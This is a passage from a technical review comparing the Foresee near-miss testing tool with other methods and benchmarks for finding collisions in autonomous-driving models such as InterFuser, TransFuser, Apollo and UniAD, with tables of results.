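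Computing time is a drawback of these methods in a moving car, but it matters much less when choosing clips because the drive is already over. An ensemble of InterFuser models would still require several expensive training runs.

EvoEye's monitor uses more information. Cheng and colleagues feed a small neural network Apollo's internal data: the objects it has detected, their predicted paths, and Apollo's own planned path and control commands. The network combines the latest ten frames to estimate the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. The table shows the share of dangerous frames each method flagged when Cheng and colleagues set its threshold for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

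| Method | Highway, cars cutting in | Junction without protected turns |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23% | 22% |
| RSS safety distances | 32% | 27% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 53% |
| EvoEye's monitor | 47% | 76% |

At the junction, a version of the monitor that used only the detected objects did almost as well as the full version, while one that used only the planned path did clearly worse. This is encouraging for methods that use logged positions, as Foresee does. Time-to-collision did poorly, which suggests that a fixed formula misses much of the information in those positions, although errors in Apollo's perception may have lowered the score.

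*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2025) presents a monitor for testers who have little access to a model's internals or training data. It forecasts how a measure of safety will change over the next moments. Applied to a finished drive, a forecast that gives probabilities could estimate how likely a collision was at a moment that turned out safely, which is close to what a near miss means. Naziri and colleagues plan to test this general type of forecasting.

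A better collision predictor is not necessarily better at choosing which moments to test. Foresee starts with drives in which no collision happened, so a perfect predictor would flag nothing, and any near miss that a predictor flags counts as a false alarm. Cheng and colleagues improve their monitor by searching for drives in which it makes mistakes and retraining it on them, which could remove the false alarms that a tester wants.

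Retraining the predictor with different labels would solve this problem. The labels should mark the moments when a small change led to a collision, and Foresee's exhaustive search has already produced such data for InterFuser. Naziri and colleagues trained simple classifiers on that data, using only three numbers per encounter as input. A network given the positions and speeds of all nearby road users over several seconds could do better.

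### Go-Explore: returning to stored moments

In adaptive stress testing, the program that controls the disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements or sensor noise, receives a reward at each step:

- 0 if the step ends in a failure
- a very large penalty if time runs out without one
- log P(a | s) otherwise, where P(a | s) is the probability of disturbance a in state s.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a failure earns the highest total reward. But the program can't tell that it is getting closer to a failure until one occurs. Worse, the reward favours ordinary disturbances, which rarely lead to a failure.

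*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a method from video games to overcome this. Go-Explore keeps an archive of moments it has already reached. It picks one, returns to it by repeating the same disturbances, and tries random disturbances from there. It adds any new moments it reaches to the archive. It is more likely to pick moments with promising estimated rewards and few previous visits.

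In the experiment, a car controlled by a simple driving formula drove at 25 mph toward a pedestrian crossing. Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with a tree search and with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. All three found collisions in an easy version that rewarded the program for bringing the car and the pedestrian closer together. Without that reward, deep reinforcement learning found none. With the reward removed and the number of steps doubled from 50 to 100, only Go-Explore found any.

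Both versions lasted five seconds of simulated time, so the result shows that Go-Explore copes with many small decisions, but not whether it copes with long drives. In the 50-step version, the tree search found collisions that were more likely to occur than those Go-Explore found.

### The backward algorithm: starting near a known failure

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, find a failure in a crude, fast simulator and then look for a similar one in a detailed, slow simulator. The second search begins ten steps before the end of the known failure, where the program needs only a few more disturbances to cause a failure. Each time the program finds one, the starting point moves four steps back, until the program can cause a failure from the beginning. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without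 success, they discard the original failure as an error of the crude simulator.

In four experiments, the search needed between 4.7 and 44.1 percent of the detailed simulation steps that reinforcement learning from scratch needed. These percentages exclude the 25,600 to 112,000 steps run in the crude simulator, so the method saves time only if those steps run much faster than the detailed ones. Koren and colleagues also warn that the method can miss failures that have no counterpart in the crude simulator.

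Foresee could not use this method to choose its first clips, because the method needs a failure to work back from and Foresee starts without one. But the method would be useful after a clip ends in a collision. The tester could restart the drive a few seconds earlier, look for a small change that still leads to the collision, and repeat this back to the start of the original drive. If the collision can be reached from the start, it can't be the result of a bad restart in the middle.

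### Critical states chosen by people

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, asked people to label moments in simulated motorway driving as dangerous or safe. They trained a neural network on the labels and used its predictions to reward the search. For each moment, the network gives an average danger score μ and a variance σ², which is high when it is unsure. The reward is

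(1 − σ²)·β·μ + σ²·h,

where h is the distance to the next vehicle ahead and β adjusts the weight of the danger score. The search thus relies on the human labels where the network is confident and on the distance where it is not.

Du and Driggs-Campbell then measured how much of each failed drive violated the RSS safety rules. In one of two traffic situations, the median share rose from 21 percent with the distance alone to 32 percent with the labels. This shows that the labels led to more dangerous driving before the crash, but not that they led to more crashes, because the comparison covers only drives that ended in a failure.

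They also tried a definition that needs no labels: a moment is critical if the driving software predicts a much better outcome for its best action than for its average one. This brought only a slight improvement. They object that the definition includes a car surrounded by traffic at a safe distance, because almost any change of lane or speed would cause a crash, but excludes a car that can no longer avoid a crash. That exclusion is an advantage for a tester who wants only avoidable collisions.

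### Dense reinforcement learning: dropping the uncritical moments

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) trains the surrounding traffic to challenge the car under test. The learning program can learn nothing about crashes from most moments in ordinary traffic, so the method removes the uncritical moments from the training data and connects the critical ones directly. Feng and colleagues tested the trained traffic on a real automated car on test tracks, with simulated vehicles added around it. The trained traffic sped up the safety evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

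That number is not comparable with Foresee's speed ratios. Feng and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a car would crash in normal traffic, which requires knowing how likely each dangerous situation is. Foresee's collision counts do not estimate that rate, because neither its choice of moments nor its mutations reflect how often these situations occur on the road.

### Searching for conflicts before collisions

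The two-stage method that Chen and colleagues published in 2026 is the most similar to Foresee's crossing test. They define a conflict as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. They call a gap of 3 to 15 seconds a "spatial conflict", which the search may be able to turn into a real one. They ignore longer gaps, so a car that crosses the ego vehicle's path twenty seconds later does not count. Foresee's crossing test has no such time limit.

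In the first stage, the search makes NPCs faster or slower by 1 metre per second so that they arrive closer to the ego vehicle, and it favours drives with many conflicts. After five rounds, the drive with the most conflicts goes on to the second stage, which tries to turn conflicts into collisions. It scores each drive by

F = average of (t_c − Δt_i) + (t_c − Δt_min),

where t_c is the three-second limit, Δt_i is the time gap in conflict i and Δt_min is the smallest gap. A drive with gaps of one and two seconds scores 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

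The second stage also makes more targeted changes than Foresee does. If the ego vehicle reaches the shared place first, the search speeds up the NPC shortly before the conflict. If the NPC arrives first, the search slows it down. Foresee instead draws a random steering value and may apply it to a different vehicle.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, on a straight road with two NPCs. Each method had 1,600 search steps per run, and the table shows averages over three runs.

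| Version | Collisions | Distinct types |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 310 | 11 |
| Without the search for conflicts | 197 | 7 |
| Without that search and with random changes | 123 | 4 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 |
| MOSAT, another search tool | 266 | 9 |

The full method found about as many collisions as AV-Fuzzer but twice as many types of collision. AV-Fuzzer's score rewards small distances, so the fuzzer kept returning to the same kind of close encounter. In the third row, targeted changes produced 60 percent more collisions than random ones, which is relevant to Foresee's mutations.

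The search for conflicts also makes traffic more hostile, raising the average number of conflicts per drive from 3 to 12, or about six for each of the two NPCs. Few real drivers get in another car's way that often, so some of these collisions may be less relevant to ordinary driving than Foresee's, which come from encounters already in the original drive.

### What the other methods assume

Foresee chooses its moments from the log of a single safe drive. The other methods need more.

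| Method | What it needs besides that log |
|---|---|
| Go-Explore | A simulator that repeats a run exactly, probabilities for the disturbances, and many runs of the same situation |
| Backward algorithm | A known failure and a cheaper simulator |
| Human critical states | Labelled examples and a search that uses them |
| Dense reinforcement learning | A realistic model of traffic and a large amount of training |
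| Search for conflicts | Hundreds of complete reruns |
| EvoEye's monitor | Examples of collisions and access to the software's internal data |

Exact repetition would be hard in the version of CARLA that Naziri and colleagues used, because the same drive can end differently when rerun. Go-Explore could therefore repeat the same disturbances and reach a different situation from the one it had stored.

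The approaches also differ in how many runs they use. Koren and Kochenderfer gave each method 100 rounds with a batch size of 500. If the batch size counts simulation steps, as it appears to in their later work, each method used 500 five-second runs for one pedestrian crossing in the 100-step version. Foresee runs at most 16 clips per drive.

The search methods have the advantage of learning from their results. Foresee's forecaster uses the same six risk levels for every route, even if some levels have rarely led to collisions in earlier clips. It could adjust the levels after every ten or twenty routes without extra simulation.

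The conflict measure would also be easy to add, because a tester can calculate the time gaps from logs that Foresee already keeps. Ranking InterFuser's encounters by time gap and testing up to four per route, at 30 seconds per clip, would take about nine hours of simulation per repetition. This experiment would compare Foresee with a method that uses the same information.

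## Use with whole-drive fuzzers, and on other systems and maps

Foresee needs drives that ended safely, and a whole-drive fuzzer produces many. Naziri and colleagues tested whether Foresee could find failures that DriveFuzz had missed. They ran one round of DriveFuzz on the 103 collision-free routes for InterFuser and the 111 for TransFuser. They then ran Foresee on the drives that still had no failure, using ten-second clips and up to four risky points per drive. Then they repeated both steps.

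| New failures | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| DriveFuzz, round 1 | 18 | 21 |
| Foresee, after round 1 | 19 | 11 |
| DriveFuzz, round 2 | 15 | 16 |
| Foresee, after round 2 | 12 | 6 |

In total, Foresee added 31 failures to the 33 that DriveFuzz found for InterFuser, and 17 to the 37 it found for TransFuser. The paper's headline increase of 93.94 percent is for InterFuser (31 divided by 33).

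The two tools therefore find different failures, because a drive can avoid a collision under DriveFuzz's changes to the whole scene and still end in one after a restart and a local change. DriveFuzz may also give Foresee better drives to work with. In Scenario 8, the left turn across traffic, Foresee found an average of 0.33 collisions with TransFuser in the main experiment, but it found 4 after the first round of DriveFuzz. DriveFuzz's changes may have brought more traffic close to the ego vehicle, creating near misses that the original drives lacked, although these collision counts are very small.

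The experiment leaves open whether DriveFuzz could have found the same failures with more time. Foresee ran only on drives where DriveFuzz had found nothing, so any failure Foresee found counted as an addition. Clips cut at random would probably have added some failures too. DriveFuzz also had little opportunity to use its score, which normally guides the search over many cycles.

Naziri and colleagues did not compare Foresee with further rounds of DriveFuzz over the same time, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They report 120 full drives and 480 ten-second clips for each driving model. If the 480 clips include all child tests, they took about four hours at 30 seconds each. In that time, DriveFuzz could run 96 more drives at its usual 150 seconds each. It found about 18 failures per 100 routes in both rounds, so it might have found about 17 more. Foresee found well over that number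 on InterFuser (31) and the same number on TransFuser (17). The estimate is shaky because the reported 120 drives are too few for one round on all the routes and a second on the remainder.

### Four further maps

Naziri and colleagues also ran the same setting on four CARLA maps other than Town10 and found 291 collisions in 2,386 tests.

| Map | InterFuser | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 32 in 238 tests (13%) | 16 in 205 (8%) |
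| Town02 | 47 in 160 (29%) | 1 in 143 (0.7%) |
| Town03 | 27 in 512 (5%) | 30 in 324 (9%) |
| Town04 | 70 in 397 (18%) | 68 in 407 (17%) |

Overall, 13.5 percent of InterFuser's tests and 10.7 percent of TransFuser's ended in a collision, compared with 8.4 and 4.1 percent on Town10. Foresee's results on Town10 were therefore not peculiar to that map. But the rates vary so much between maps that no single map's rate is a good prediction for a new map.

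The types of collision also changed. In more than 1,100 tests on Town10, InterFuser hit an object less than once on average. On the other maps it hit 54 objects, including 22 on Town02 and 24 on Town04. A restart with the wrong heading could send a car into a kerb or a pole, but TransFuser hit no objects on any of these maps. If the restarts worked the same way for both models, they are unlikely to explain all of InterFuser's collisions with objects.

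In these tests, Foresee's clips produced collisions on other maps, but the tests don't show whether the forecaster picks good moments there, because Naziri and colleagues report no results for random clips on those maps. Their heavy-weather test and their test on Apollo have the same limitation.

### Apollo: swerves that grow

Apollo is a harder test of whether Foresee works on other software, because it is modular and plans and steers differently from the two end-to-end models. Naziri and colleagues ran 144 child tests on version 8 and counted 30 failures.

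| Map | Tests | Hit an object | Lateral collision | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 80 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Town03 | 64 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

Excluding the five cases where the car got stuck, 17 percent of the tests ended in a collision, about twice InterFuser's rate on Town10. At four child tests per point, the 144 tests cover only 36 risky points, which could come from as few as nine routes.

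In the 21 collisions with objects, Apollo swerved away from a nearby NPC and then weaved out of its lane. Naziri and colleagues trace the weaving to the control module, which steers too far when following the planner's sharp path and then has to steer back. The swings grow if each correction overshoots by more than the last. Apollo's perception also does not always detect the fixed object in advance.

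Developers could act on this finding by making the planned path gentler, retuning the controller or improving the detection of fixed objects. The finding also suggests that many of the 21 collisions share one cause. Retuning the controller and rerunning the clips would test this explanation directly, but Naziri and colleagues do not report doing so.

The restart could also contribute to the swerving, since Apollo's modules need time to recover their state. Naziri and colleagues note that the crashes do not occur in normal driving, but normal driving includes neither the changed traffic nor the restart.

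### NeuroNCAP: four seconds before a crash

InterFuser and TransFuser date from 2022, and CARLA's images look like those of a video game. Researchers now often test end-to-end models in simulators that reconstruct real streets from recorded drives. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) uses such a simulator for a set of short crash tests modelled on the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP.

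They used 14 recorded drives of about 20 seconds from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving. For each drive, they trained a neural network that can draw the street from new camera positions and move the recorded vehicles around. They removed all the moving traffic, then put one vehicle back and set it on a collision course with the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. The other vehicle is either stationary in the lane, driving towards the ego vehicle or crossing from the side. The tests are closed-loop, and each scenario runs 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed.

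A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 · max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r),

where v_i is the speed of impact and v_r is the speed at which the two would collide if the ego vehicle did nothing. A car that brakes too late still earns some points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models that drive from six cameras and also output the objects they detect. They ran each with and without a correction step that moves the planned path away from those objects. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that brakes if UniAD detects anything within two seconds' travel ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

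| Driver | Standing vehicle | Oncoming | From the side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 88% | 98% | 80% | 89% |
| UniAD, corrected | 35% | 92% | 79% | 69% |
| VAD, no correction | 96% | 100% | 82% | 93% |
| VAD, corrected | 29% | 74% | 50% | 51% |
| Braking rule | 10% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The braking rule used UniAD's own detections and avoided nine in ten standing vehicles. UniAD must therefore have detected most of the vehicles it hit, so the fault was in its planning.

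Foresee's method would partly fit this kind of simulator. The nuScenes recordings include the position of every labelled road user, so the forecaster could run on them directly. The simulator can also take the ego vehicle's speed and heading from the recording, which would avoid some of the restart problems in CARLA. However, a human drove the original car, so a tester would first have to let the model drive the whole stretch to find its own near misses.

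The rendering is a bigger obstacle. NeuroNCAP's renderer can't handle pedestrians, the road users that Foresee ranks first, and its images show visible errors when another vehicle is very close, as in a near miss. A model could therefore fail in a clip because of a distorted image.

Careful selection of moments also saves less when failures are this common. A tester who puts a car on a collision course gets a crash in most runs with UniAD, whereas Foresee got about one crash per 12 child tests with InterFuser. Another advantage of Foresee's clips is that their encounters arose in the drive itself, without anyone aiming a car at the ego vehicle.

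### Challenger: making near misses

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues) creates near misses in recordings that may not contain any. It picks a vehicle at random from a nuScenes recording and gives it a new, more aggressive path. A diffusion model trained on recorded driving turns random noise into a batch of realistic paths, and a physics model calculates how the vehicle would actually move. Paths score well if they come close to the ego vehicle, stay on the road and hit nothing. The program keeps the best paths, adds noise to them and refines them over several rounds. A video generator then draws the scene for all six cameras.

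Xu and colleagues discard any scene in which the ego vehicle would crash on its recorded path. Each remaining scene is therefore a near miss with a known collision-free path. Foresee does not guarantee this for its mutated clips.

They produced 156 scenes and measured how often each model's planned path would hit something, averaged over the next three seconds.

| Model | Original recordings | Challenger's scenes |
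|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 1.67% |

Different models often failed in the same scenes. When Xu and colleagues kept only the scenes in which one model failed, each of the others failed in 45 to 85 percent of them.

These percentages are not comparable with NeuroNCAP's or Foresee's because Challenger's test is open-loop, so the video continues along the recorded path whatever the model plans. A model may plan a path that touches another car and correct it half a second later, but the test would still count a failure. The test can also miss failures, because small mistakes can't build up as they do when the model really drives. Generating the videos takes nearly 14 minutes per scene on a server with four graphics processors, as long as 27 of Foresee's ten-second clips take.

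### Starting from ordinary drives

Two papers from November 2026 also build dangerous encounters from ordinary recordings. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) took 112 seconds of computing time per usable scene, compared with 1,247 for Challenger on the same hardware. It adds a vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle kept to its recorded path, and keeps the scene only if it finds a way to avoid the collision by braking, accelerating or moving sideways. It produced at least one usable scene from 119 of 150 recordings. In the generated scenes, UniAD, VAD and DiffusionDrive planned paths that led to a collision within three seconds in 19 to 21 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent in the original scenes.

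In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) choose a point 5 to 15 seconds ahead on the ego vehicle's recorded path and look for a route that brings another vehicle there at the same moment. They found one in 979 of 1,060 attempts. This weakens the case for searching for near misses first, since a tester can build a collision course almost anywhere in an ordinary drive. They selected 259 of these routes for rendering and accepted 188 after checking the images and the geometry. Each accepted scene took about 20 minutes of computing, mostly to reconstruct the street.

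Theocharous and colleagues also describe World Engine, a 2026 system whose starting point is closer to Foresee's. It picks out events in real driving logs where a driving model is likely to fail, reconstructs them and varies how the road users behave. It then uses the results to train the model further.

CriticalScenes is also a training method, since each scene comes with an escape path for the model to imitate. After training on 100 such scenes, together with ordinary driving, SparseDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7 to 28.2 percent. UniAD's rate barely changed, from 66.7 to 65.2 percent, even though the share of its planned paths that hit something at three seconds had fallen from 9.6 to 3.6 percent on new CriticalScenes examples. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between tests. Its training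 scenes reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 37.5 to 19.2 percent, the best result among the methods it compared, but all three rival methods scored better with the same model on Challenger's open-loop test.

This is a reason for Foresee to keep the closed loop when moving to photorealistic images, even though restarting a drive is difficult. A tester who only checked planned paths at the risky points would avoid that difficulty but might select and fix the wrong failures.

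### Failures that involve no other road user

Even with faithful restarts and realistic images, Foresee would miss failures on an empty road, where its forecaster has no encounters to rank. This matters more for the newer models than Foresee's own results suggest. In LaWanle, the benchmark of turns in photorealistic simulators, about nine in ten failures involved no at-fault collision with another vehicle. NeuroNCAP, Challenger, RiskStage and CriticalScenes do not cover failures on an empty road either, because they all test the model's response to another vehicle. Foresee also counts only collisions, so it would not count a car that leaves the road without hitting anything.

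InterFuser's 54 collisions with objects on the other maps are only a partial exception, because they came from clips chosen for their traffic. These collisions may be a sample of a larger group of steering failures, most of which happen where Foresee doesn't test.

A second list of risky points would address this. The forecaster could rank moments by how close the car came to the edge of its lane, or by how far its heading differed from the direction of the road. Sharp turns could go on the list automatically. Changing the traffic would help little at these points, so the tester would instead vary the ego vehicle's heading and speed slightly, as GenBo does. The tester would also have to count leaving the lane as a failure, and CARLA already logs rule violations other than collisions. The tester could then divide the available clips between the two lists and see which produces more failures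 for a given model.

### Faster simulators and better proposals

Foresee saves time by shortening drives, while *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) saves time by running some drives in a faster, simpler simulator. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, realistic one, and used the results to train a program that predicts when the two results will match. During the search, scenarios with a likely match run in the fast simulator and the rest run in the slow one. Across three test cases with the driving systems Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the slow simulator alone in the same time. It also misses some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 16 to 20 percent failed in the realistic one in the two cases they report.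 The fast simulators also supply exact positions instead of camera images, so InterFuser and TransFuser could not drive in them.

Teach-to-Crash, the September 2026 tool of Ghazal and colleagues, uses language models to propose whole drives of up to 60 seconds. A small model, GPT-5-nano, sets the speeds and positions of two NPCs around the ego vehicle, and a stronger one, GPT-5-mini, gives it advice when the search stops improving. On one CARLA map with highway traffic, 91 percent of the proposed drives ended in a collision, compared with 79 percent for PAFOT, a genetic search, and 64 percent for ChatScene, another language-model tool. PAFOT still found more collisions per simulated hour, 179 compared with 136 for Teach-to-Crash. The stronger model's advice did not visibly help, since drives proposed with it crashed slightly less often than those proposed without it. The high collision rate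 reflects how freely the tool can direct traffic at the ego vehicle, so it doesn't show how much better the tool is than Foresee. Foresee could be used to search for near misses in the 9 percent of Teach-to-Crash drives that end safely.
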